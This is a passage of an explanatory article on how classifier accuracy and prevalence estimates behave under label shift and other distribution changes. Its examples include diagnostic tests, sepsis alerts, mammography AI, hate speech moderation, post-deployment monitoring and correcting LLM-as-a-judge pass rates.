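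Real differences between patients probably also contribute. Specialist hospitals receive patients whom other doctors have already examined, and many of those without the disease have a similar condition. In the smaller review, the researchers tested whether the setting, the route of referral or several features of study design could explain the variation in specificity. Prevalence explained it better in six of the seven meta-analyses where they could make the comparison. But prevalence may reflect many differences between patients that the studies recorded poorly or not at all, rather than cause the variation itself.

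### The spectrum effect

A test's performance can vary between groups of people because their cases differ in severity or in other ways. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the spectrum effect. They trace the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. At the hospital that evaluated it, 80% of cases were severe, so its sensitivity was 88%. At a new clinic only 30% of cases are severe, so its sensitivity is 70.5%. Specificity is 95% in both places, and 20% of the clinic's patients are ill. The test flags 18.1% of all the clinic's patients. The confusion-matrix correction, using the old sensitivity, gives a prevalence of 15.8%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 18.1%. With these error rates,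 the corrected estimate would always be 79% of the true prevalence, however many patients the clinic tested.

Using its estimated prevalence and the old sensitivity, the clinic would estimate a flagged patient's chance of being ill at 77%, close to the correct 78%. But it would put an unflagged patient's chance at 2.3% instead of the correct 7.2%, because the mild cases that the test tends to miss have become so common.

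Prevalence and severity often change together because many diseases have no sharp boundary. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a condition like diabetes, which doctors can define as a fasting blood glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. The test measured this value with some error, so it mostly misclassified people close to the threshold. The researchers changed the prevalence by shifting the whole population's values up or down. At low prevalence, most people with the disease were only just above the threshold, so sensitivity was low. Most healthy people were well below it, so specificity was high. Both measures varied by 30% over the range of prevalences.

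The way researchers recruit people also affects measured accuracy. At a prevalence of 20%, this simulated test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. At the same prevalence, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99% when the ill and healthy people formed two widely separated groups. A case-control study can create this separation by taking patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community.

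Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The doctor expects 10% of patients with coughs and colds to have a bacterial infection, so by these figures a positive result would seem to mean a 78% chance of infection. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the chance only 50% at the same 10% prevalence.

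Patients' recorded characteristics sometimes explain part of such a difference. In a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140 mm Hg, but by only 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If 30% of each group had the disease, the probability of disease after a positive result would be 88% in the first group and 62% in the second.

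### The dispute over ROC curves

Machine learning researchers had argued about the same problem before either of these reviews. Under label shift, an ROC curve (sensitivity plotted against the false-alarm rate) stays the same. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) warned against relying on this when a class contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, as with severe and mild illness, or when the class depends causally on some of the inputs, as a diagnosis of diabetes depends on blood glucose.

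Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, restate their opponents' example of a golfer who plays only on days that are both free and pleasant. Suppose a program predicts a game whenever the weather is pleasant. If half of all days are free and half are pleasant, independently, the golfer plays on 25% of days, and the program gives a false alarm on a third of the remaining days. The share of days with golf could rise to 40% because the golfer is free on 80% of days, which would lower the false-alarm rate to a sixth, or because 80% of days are pleasant, which would raise it to two thirds. The new share of days with golf is therefore not enough to predict the program's errors.

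Fawcett and Flach accept this argument where the inputs cause the class, but point out that in many problems the class causes the inputs. In their factory example, a heating element that runs too cool leaves an uneven coating on fluorescent tubes. As the elements age, more tubes are defective, but the defects look the same. Fawcett and Flach expect the same pattern in an infection that spreads without mutating.

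Fawcett and Flach also conceded that subclasses can cause trouble even then. In mobile-phone fraud, the legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and the fraudsters may also fall into groups. If one group grows faster than the rest, the behaviour of its class changes, and the error rates may too. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about how much the exceptions matter. Fawcett and Flach thought it impossible to say which direction of causation was more common, and asked how often the assumption fails in practice and with what consequences.

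In the medical reviews, accuracy varies with prevalence often enough that nobody should assume it is constant, even in diagnosis, which Fawcett and Flach used as an example of a problem that suits this assumption. However, the reviews don't show that the ROC curves changed. Sensitivity can also rise while specificity falls because doctors have moved along the same curve.

### Prevalence estimates when label shift is false

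González and colleagues tested the accuracy of prevalence estimators under several kinds of change. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, counting four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. Each estimator used a logistic regression trained on 5,000 reviews to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500.

EM usually gave the most accurate estimate of the share of positive reviews when only that share changed. When the share rose by 50 percentage points, EM's average error was 2.4 points, compared with 16.7 points for counting the reviews classified as positive. The confusion-matrix method had an average error of 8.9 points, largely because it was sometimes very inaccurate when 98% of the training reviews belonged to one class.

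The researchers also changed the mix of products. The table below shows average errors in percentage points for classifiers trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. "Average score" is the average of the classifier's uncorrected probabilities.

| Share of book reviews | Positive in use | Counting | Average score | Confusion matrix | EM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 50% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
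| Same as in training | 25% | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 points higher than in training | 25% | 7.0 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| None in training, all in use | 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| None in training, all in use | 25% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| None in training, all in use | 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

EM and the confusion matrix worked well when the mix of products changed moderately. But when a classifier trained only on electronics reviews was applied only to book reviews, EM was off by 20 points, even though the share of positive reviews was still 50%, because it couldn't distinguish a change in vocabulary from a change in opinion. The average score did better there because it doesn't adjust for a changed prior, but for the same reason it did badly in the second row, where the prior had changed. Counting had a low error in the fifth row mostly by luck, since the classifier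 seems to miss many positive book reviews, and when 25% of reviews are positive, those misses roughly cancel its false positives.

Another experiment simulated a class whose subclasses change unevenly. Two thirds of the positive training reviews were about books and the rest about electronics. The researchers then varied the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive book reviews. The estimators that correct for a new prior did worse than when both kinds of positive reviews changed together, while simple counting and averaging did better. When positive reviews were rare, most were about electronics, and the classifier missed more of them. These misses offset part of the usual overcount, as in the clinic with mostly mild cases.

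When González and colleagues changed the number of stars that counted as positive, every method became less accurate. Here too, a bad method could look good by accident. When they trained classifiers on 50% positive reviews and tested them on 75%, without changing the definition, the average score was about 15 points too low. If three-star reviews had counted as positive in training but not in use, the classifier would still have tended to call them positive, which would have raised the average score and hidden part of the error.

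None of the methods was reliable under every kind of change. Lu and colleagues later found similar problems in their dengue study of real patients.

### What weaker assumptions allow

One remedy is to divide a class into its subclasses. González and colleagues note that a change in the frequency of hidden subclasses would be ordinary label shift if the subclasses were labelled. For example, marine biologists use photographs to estimate how common large groups of plankton are, and a group often grows because only one of its species has become more common. A hospital could likewise treat severe and mild illness as separate classes. It would need past diagnoses that record severity and a classifier whose output distinguishes the two. A yes-or-no test would not be enough, because the share of patients it flags gives only one equation for two unknowns, the proportions of severe and mild illness.

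Sparse joint shift, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed in 2022, instead uses groups that are visible in the inputs. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) gives age and sex as an example. The class proportions may change differently in each group, and the groups may change in size, but the distribution of inputs within each combination of group and class must stay the same. Label shift is the special case with only one group.

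The confusion-matrix method then works separately in each group t:

share of group t predicted as i = Σⱼ (share of class j in group t that the classifier calls i) · q(j|t)

The overall prevalence is the average of the group estimates, weighted by each group's size in the new data. Suppose the test in the clinic with many mild cases detects 95% of ill older patients and 60% of ill younger ones, with a specificity of 95% in both groups.

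| | Older | Younger | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Flagged | 69 | 112 | 181 |
| Estimated prevalence | 20% | 20% | 20% |

This recovers the true prevalence, whereas a single correction for all patients gave 15.8%. However, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points, even if the error rates are known exactly. Prior correction also works within each group, using that group's old and new class proportions. Tasche also suggests using the grouped estimate to check whether label shift holds. If it does, the grouped and ungrouped estimates should agree for any choice of groups, apart from sampling error.

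The method needs enough old diagnoses in every group, and a classifier that can tell the classes apart within each group. It fails if the groups don't capture what has changed. For instance, grouping by age would still leave a bias if cases also became milder among patients of the same age. Tasche describes choosing the groups as an open problem when theory doesn't suggest which to use, and doubts that the brute-force searches Chen and colleagues proposed can solve this problem.

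A still weaker assumption allows for both label shift and covariate shift, but it doesn't give a definite answer. The classifier at the clinic described earlier was trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and gave 14% of the clinic's patients a score of 0.90 and the rest 0.10. These unlabelled data fit both kinds of shift perfectly, but the prevalence is 5% under label shift and 21.2% under covariate shift, where the scores are still correct and the prevalence is therefore their average.

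Factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows both changes at once. It requires only that

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

where u depends only on the input and v only on the class. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, generalises an observation by Dong and colleagues that any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For two classes, it multiplies every patient's odds of illness by the same number. Covariate shift fixes this number at 1, and label shift fixes it at the change in the prior odds. If the number is unknown, any prevalence between 0% and 100% can fit the clinic's data. EM still returns a single estimate, but only because it adds a constraint, and the estimate is the same as under label shift.

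The assumption is useful when the new prevalence is known from another source. If the clinic learned that 10% of its patients were ill, it could choose the multiplier that makes their predicted probabilities of illness average 10%. A flagged patient would then have a 60% chance of illness and an unflagged one a 1.8% chance. Ordinary prior correction with the same prevalence would give 50% and 1.2%, which average only 8% across all patients. But the clinic cannot get the prevalence from its unlabelled data, so it would have to diagnose a random sample of its patients or find another source.

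## Observations of systems in routine use

A hospital that runs a classifier every day knows immediately how many patients the classifier flags, but may not know for months how many of those patients were ill. When the number of flags changes, staff have to respond before they can tell whether the disease has become more common or something else caused the change.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

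Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals run inside their medical records system, gives each inpatient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted its alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They applied one threshold throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

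| Week beginning | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This change in patients explains the whole initial rise in the share with an alert, since the number of alerts had not increased a week after the first case. It can't fully explain the later rise, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the earlier count of 953 alerts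 among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of only 14%, not 21%.

Label shift alone would require an implausible rise in sepsis. For example, if the model had always flagged 60% of septic patients and 8% of the others, the number of septic patients would have had to rise from about 270 to 1,600. The cancelled operations probably raised the prevalence of sepsis, because few of the patients who stayed away would have had it. But those patients were also healthier than the other patients without sepsis, so their absence also changed the distribution of inputs within the non-sepsis class.

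The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported too many of them. Daily alerts rose by 43% across all 24 hospitals, while the number of inpatients fell. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Coiera and Liu, 2022) seems to be mistaken in describing a single hospital that withdrew its algorithm after a 43% rise in daily alerts "while true cases declined". The source it cites, a letter about the Michigan decision titled *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), contains neither claim. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data don't show how many of the alerts were right.

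### When fever stopped pointing to sepsis

The chair of the Michigan committee that withdrew the model co-wrote the letter. It attributes the false alerts to pandemic-related changes in the patients, which "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Many patients now had fevers caused by a virus.

Suppose 5% of inpatients have bacterial sepsis, and 80% of them have a fever, compared with 10% of the other patients. A patient with a fever then has a 30% chance of sepsis. Now suppose COVID-19 patients make up 30% of those without bacterial sepsis, and 70% of them have a fever. The prevalence of sepsis is still 5%, but the share of all patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 31%, and only 13% of those with a fever have sepsis.

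Prior correction would make this worse. A hospital that assumed label shift would estimate the prevalence of sepsis at 29%, based on the number of fevers and the old fever rates of 80% and 10%. It would then raise its estimate of the chance of sepsis for a patient with a fever to 77%, when the estimate should have fallen to 13%. COVID-19 was a class missing from the training data, and its patients changed the class-conditional distribution of "no bacterial sepsis".

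The answer also depends on what counts as a true case. COVID-19 can cause organ failure, and more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with it during the first wave needed intensive care or died. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been for patients in real danger. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert might have led to the wrong treatment.

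### Sepsis alerts at different prevalences

Epic has since developed a second version of the model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model scored patients every 15 minutes but did not show staff the results. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true alarm.

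If only the prevalence changed and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 4.8% at a prevalence of 1%, with 20 false alarms for each true one. At a prevalence of 10%, precision would be 35.7%, with fewer than two false alarms for each true one. A hospital could use these figures to plan for lower or higher prevalence, but the results for different age groups are a reason for caution. The fifth column below applies the overall error rates to each group's prevalence.

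| Age | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision expected | Actual precision | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 27.3% | 13.7% | 0.75 |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet precision was lower. The model flagged nearly a third of the patients without sepsis in the oldest group, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the youngest. Between the two younger groups, sensitivity rose, specificity fell and the AUC stayed about the same, which looks like a move along one ROC curve. In the oldest group, the model was also worse at ranking patients. If a hospital's patients became older, sepsis could become more common while precision fell, whereas the formula predicts that precision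 would rise.

Precision also depends on the unit of counting. Tuttle and colleagues repeated the analysis hour by hour, counting a high score as correct if sepsis followed within eight hours. Precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. Part of the drop may come from a lower class prior, since sepsis is less likely in a given eight hours than at some point in a stay. But a change in the prior cannot explain why the AUC also fell, from 0.86 to 0.62. The analysis by stay had used each septic patient's highest score from shortly before onset, and selecting that score requires knowing when sepsis will begin.

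### Breast screening with thresholds from 2016

In the UK, two readers normally examine each screening mammogram, and the service recalls women who need further tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI alongside the human readers at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. The AI read 9,266 women's mammograms without influencing their care. The researchers had set a recall threshold for each service using images mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, they saw that the AI would have recalled far too many women and raised the thresholds.

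| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recall rate, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Cancers found at screening, historical data | 0.73% | 0.84% |
| Cancers found at screening, 2023–24 | 0.71% | 0.83% |

The last two rows almost rule out label shift as the cause. On historical data from five services, the AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found at screening and a specificity of 94.1%. With that sensitivity and specificity, the recall rate would reach 12% only if about 7% of the women had cancer, roughly nine times the true figure.

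Kelly and colleagues attribute the excess to the eight years between the two sets of data. The services had begun using newer machines, and in the historical data the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women examined on one newer model, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more specific, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the AI without changing the AI's results. The mix of women examined also changed, and cancer was somewhat more common in the later weeks of the trial than in the first. The researchers had also chosen thresholds that favoured sensitivity.

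The AUC was 0.98 in both periods, as one would expect if the new machines raised most women's scores without changing their order much. Moving a threshold can repair either that kind of change or label shift, so one can't identify the cause from the stable AUC or the successful repair. The distinction matters more to a team that corrects probabilities. A team that assumed label shift here would have concluded that cancer had become much more common and raised every woman's predicted risk, when the scores needed lowering. According to a review, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, Roschewitz and colleagues have shown that confusing these two kinds of change can make calibration worse.

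The researchers used the recall rate as a guide because they could not wait for outcomes, which in their historical data included cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening. They aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The first service just met this target, and the second missed it by more than three points. Such a target is risky, since raising the threshold to meet it would have made the AI miss some cancers if recalls had risen because more women had cancer. Screening found only 73 cancers in the whole trial. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five points would take 150 to 200 such cancers in each group of women, which at this prevalence means at least 19,000 women.

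### Hate speech on Twitter

Content moderation involves a larger difference in class proportions than any of the medical cases. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, 31% of the posts in the English datasets that researchers normally use to test hate speech classifiers are hateful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured the share on the platform in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, drew samples in eight languages, and had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets. On average across languages, 0.29% were hateful. The odds that a post is hateful are therefore about 150 times lower on the platform than in the test datasets.

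They then tested several public classifiers on these tweets, including Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text. No threshold gave both high precision and high sensitivity in any language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also had very low precision when it found most of the hateful tweets.

Ranking the tweets by score worked much better, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. A moderator who read only those tweets would still find about one hateful tweet in 22, a precision of 4.5%. With the same error rates, precision would be 88% on a dataset in which 31% of posts are hateful. A large difference in class proportions is therefore enough to make a classifier that looks excellent in a test nearly useless for censoring posts automatically.

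This probably isn't pure label shift, though. *NaijaHate* describes the usual test datasets as biased, so their ordinary posts may not resemble those on the platform. Many of the tweets the classifiers got wrong in the Twitter audit insulted or swore at people without attacking a protected group, and such tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% by score. A dataset with fewer of them would give a higher specificity. Neither study measures how much of the gap comes from class proportions and how much from differences within the classes.

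Tonneau and colleagues had no access to Twitter's own classifier, but they found that about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later, and that the removal rate was only slightly higher than for other tweets. They conclude that staffing, not technology, limits moderation, because moderators can read the highest-scoring tweets first. In the Nigerian data, reading the top 1% of tweets would find 60% of the hateful ones, and about one in ten of the tweets read would be hateful. In a simulation for six languages, as many moderators as Twitter reported would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. For English, preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's revenue.

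### Labels that come late

To measure precision or sensitivity in use, a team needs to know the true classes of recent cases, which may become known only after a delay. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports this delay for a real card payment system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that fraud labels arrive much later, 30 to 180 days after the decision, perhaps because this range includes time to settle disputes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at months to years for insurance claims and years for some medical outcomes.

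A delay in discovering the true labels can look like label shift. Suppose fraudsters use 0.2% of cards, but the bank discovers only 30% of the frauds within a day. Yesterday's records would then show fraud on 0.06% of cards, and a team that took this as the new class prior would mistakenly lower every score. The classifier's precision would also look too low, because the bank would still count most correctly flagged cards as false alarms. Comparing only records of the same age avoids this problem, but the team would notice any real change later.

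In routine use, some cases never receive a label to check the classifier against. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by looking for disagreements between readers, but these X-rays would have no second reading. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has called normal. If the software were wrong about 1 in 200 of them, radiologists would have to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

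### Alerts that change what they predict

*Validation is not enough* points out that using a system in clinical practice can also affect the outcome labels. Suppose a sepsis model with the error rates that Tuttle and colleagues measured is used on 1,000 inpatients, 33 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention. The model flags 20 of the 33, along with 120 other patients. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 5 of the 20, the records will show only 15 true alerts. Because the alerts helped those 5 patients, the model's precision will appear to fall from 14% to 11% and its sensitivity from about 61% to 54%, while prevalence will appear to fall from 3.3% to 2.8%.

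The error can also go the other way. Tuttle and colleagues counted a patient as septic if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture and the patient had deteriorated in certain ways. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient who was deteriorating for another reason would count as septic. Running the model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, prevents both problems until staff begin to see the alerts.

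Other changes in care can affect labels without any alert. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* mentions that statins have made older models of heart disease risk inaccurate, and that recorded sepsis rose when hospitals were paid differently for it. The rise in sepsis looks like label shift in the records, although the patients may be no sicker than before.

### Detecting changes after release

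Because labels are scarce, much of the research on monitoring looks only at a classifier's inputs and outputs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) simulated this kind of monitoring for software that looks for diabetic eye disease, using 130,486 retinal photographs. The simulations varied image quality and the patients' sex, ethnicity and other eye diseases, but did not vary the share of patients with diabetic eye disease on its own.

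Their most successful method trains a second network to tell old images from new ones. If the network does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the distribution has changed. With 1,000 images from each distribution, half for training and half for testing, the method always detected a change in image quality or in the share of patients with other eye diseases. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the patients' sex ratio 79% of the time.

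How easily a change can be detected is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The original software's sensitivity was 67% on excellent images and 66% on adequate ones, so a change in image quality would be detected but would hardly affect the share of ill patients the software found. A shift toward patients with other eye diseases was just as easy to detect but would matter more, because sensitivity was 82% for them and 58% for everyone else. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a more extreme case from supply-chain models in use, where every test for a changed distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

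A team also can't tell from an alarm whether to recalibrate the model or, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, repair a faulty database table. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares how different kinds of change affect software that answers only when it is confident enough. When the share of requests outside the software's scope rose to 30%, its precision fell to 75%. Reweighting with the true new proportions brought precision back to 94%, but the software then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the relation between inputs and labels changed instead, the change was not visible in the inputs, and monitoring 2,000 cases detected a small change only 11% of the time.

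Results from real data since the 2024 simulation are mixed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes monitoring a model without using labels, based on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitoring detected changes in the patients, where they were admitted from and their laboratory tests. Updating the model after such alarms improved its performance during the pandemic.

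For wildlife cameras, two label-free signals were about as good as guessing for deciding when to update a classifier. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, using a benchmark of old images from 546 fixed cameras, in which both the mix of species and the background changed from month to month. A needless update can do harm. On 20 of the cameras, ordinary retraining on all past images lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, partly because a few species dominated the images. Allowing for the class proportions during training, and changing only a small part of the network, raised it to 82.2%. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few reports describe monitoring of medical AI in use.

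### What a few diagnoses would settle

The alert counts from the 24 hospitals are not enough to determine whether precision rose or fell. If 15% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were right, precision fell to about 10% if all 410 additional alerts were false, but rose to 41% if they were all right. Doctors could have found out which way it moved by reviewing the records of 100 randomly chosen alerts, provided they agreed on what counted as sepsis.

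Such a review would not show how many septic patients the model had missed. To estimate that, doctors would also have to review patients without an alert, and they would need a much larger sample. In the Boston study, 1.5% of these patients developed sepsis, so a random sample of 100 would include one or two cases. Measuring that share to within half a percentage point would take about 2,300 patients.

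*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) observes that a direct test for label shift needs true labels from before and after the change, but fewer than a test for a changed relation between inputs and labels, because it only compares how common each class is. A difference shows only that the class proportions have changed. To find out whether prior correction is the right repair, a hospital also has to compare the scores of ill patients before and after the change, and separately those of healthy patients.

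## Studies that use language models to count and to judge

A company checking how often its chatbot is right and researchers asking how much of the web is machine-written both need a proportion, and can tolerate some mistakes about individual cases. They often classify the cases with a language model, or a detector built from one, and then count the results. This is classify and count, and it has the same bias as the clinic's count of flagged patients.

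### Why a judge's pass rate isn't the accuracy

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade a model's answers. They usually report the share of answers the judge passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the judge as a diagnostic test for correct answers. In the paper's main example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers (sensitivity) and fails 70% of wrong ones (specificity).

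| True accuracy | Share passed |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 42% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge scores weak models too high and strong models too low, so a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 6.

The share of correct answers changes with each new model. If the judge is as likely to pass a correct answer whichever model wrote it, and the same holds for wrong answers, this is label shift in the judge's output, and the confusion-matrix formula can correct for it. Lee and colleagues measure the judge's error rates on a calibration set, a smaller collection of answers that people have also graded. If the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a pass rate of 54% is corrected to (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 40%.

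A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average gap between human and judge grades in the calibration set to the judge's pass rate. For a model with 75% accuracy, that gap is zero because the judge's two kinds of error cancel. A developer who calibrated on this model and then tested one with 40% accuracy would add nothing and report 54%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, all the alternatives they compared were biased when accuracy differed between the calibration and test sets, but the confusion-matrix formula was not.

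The correction still needs a lot of human grading. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that even unlimited automated grades cannot remove the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, that uncertainty alone gives the estimate for the 40% model a standard error of 5 percentage points. If people instead graded 200 random answers from the new model, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

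Lee and colleagues work out when human grades are better used to calibrate a judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, calibration is the better use only if both are above about 85% when half of the answers are correct, and above about 93% when nine in ten are. None of the seven judges they tested met their condition on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

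A high rate of agreement with people doesn't by itself show that a judge is useful. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer will agree with people on 90% of them.

Lee and colleagues used a random tenth of the human votes on Chatbot Arena to correct the win rates that GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, gave six models. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Because the split was random, the judge's error rates were the same in the calibration votes and the rest, apart from chance. They could differ when a developer reuses old human grades for a new model.

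### Judges that make different errors on different models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this kind of reuse on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The study used a third of the questions for calibration.

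| Biology | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Judge's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Share passed | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

Gemma was the better model, but the judge marked a quarter of Gemma's correct answers wrong and almost none of Qwen's. Correcting the scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers treats those rejections as evidence that Gemma's answers were wrong. This makes the original mistake much larger, and the confidence interval for Gemma's lead runs from −49 to −19 points.

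Fiedler derives the size of this error. When a team corrects model A's pass rate with error rates from model B, the estimate is off by

[accuracy of A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − accuracy of A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / (sensitivity on B + specificity on B − 1)

For Gemma this comes to about −46 points, which explains most of the actual error of −52. Dividing by the denominator, which is only 0.38, more than doubles any mismatch between the two models.

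Using separate error rates for each model removes the mismatch, but the judge did little better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the interval for Gemma's lead runs from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. An improved form of prediction-powered inference, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14 points, about three times the true figure.

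A check for mismatched error rates can also miss a harmful difference. On mathematics questions, the two models' accuracies were within half a point of each other, and Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in how well the judge graded them. Yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for every model compared. This requires human grades for each model, which loses much of the saving in human grading from reusing error rates.

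Some failed corrections are easy to spot because they give impossible values. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the same correction to judges' scores, using error rates from a full test set to correct the scores on parts of it. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 were above 100%, because those parts were easier than the whole. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film dataset from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. Failed corrections can also give plausible values, such as Fiedler's corrected accuracies of 24% and 58%.

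### Preferences that come from the prompt

The judge's error rates can also change when someone edits its instructions. A prompted classifier is a language model that receives a description of the classes, often with a few worked examples, and picks the label it gives the highest probability. It has no training set for the task, so it has no class prior in the usual sense, but it can still favour some labels before it reads the case.

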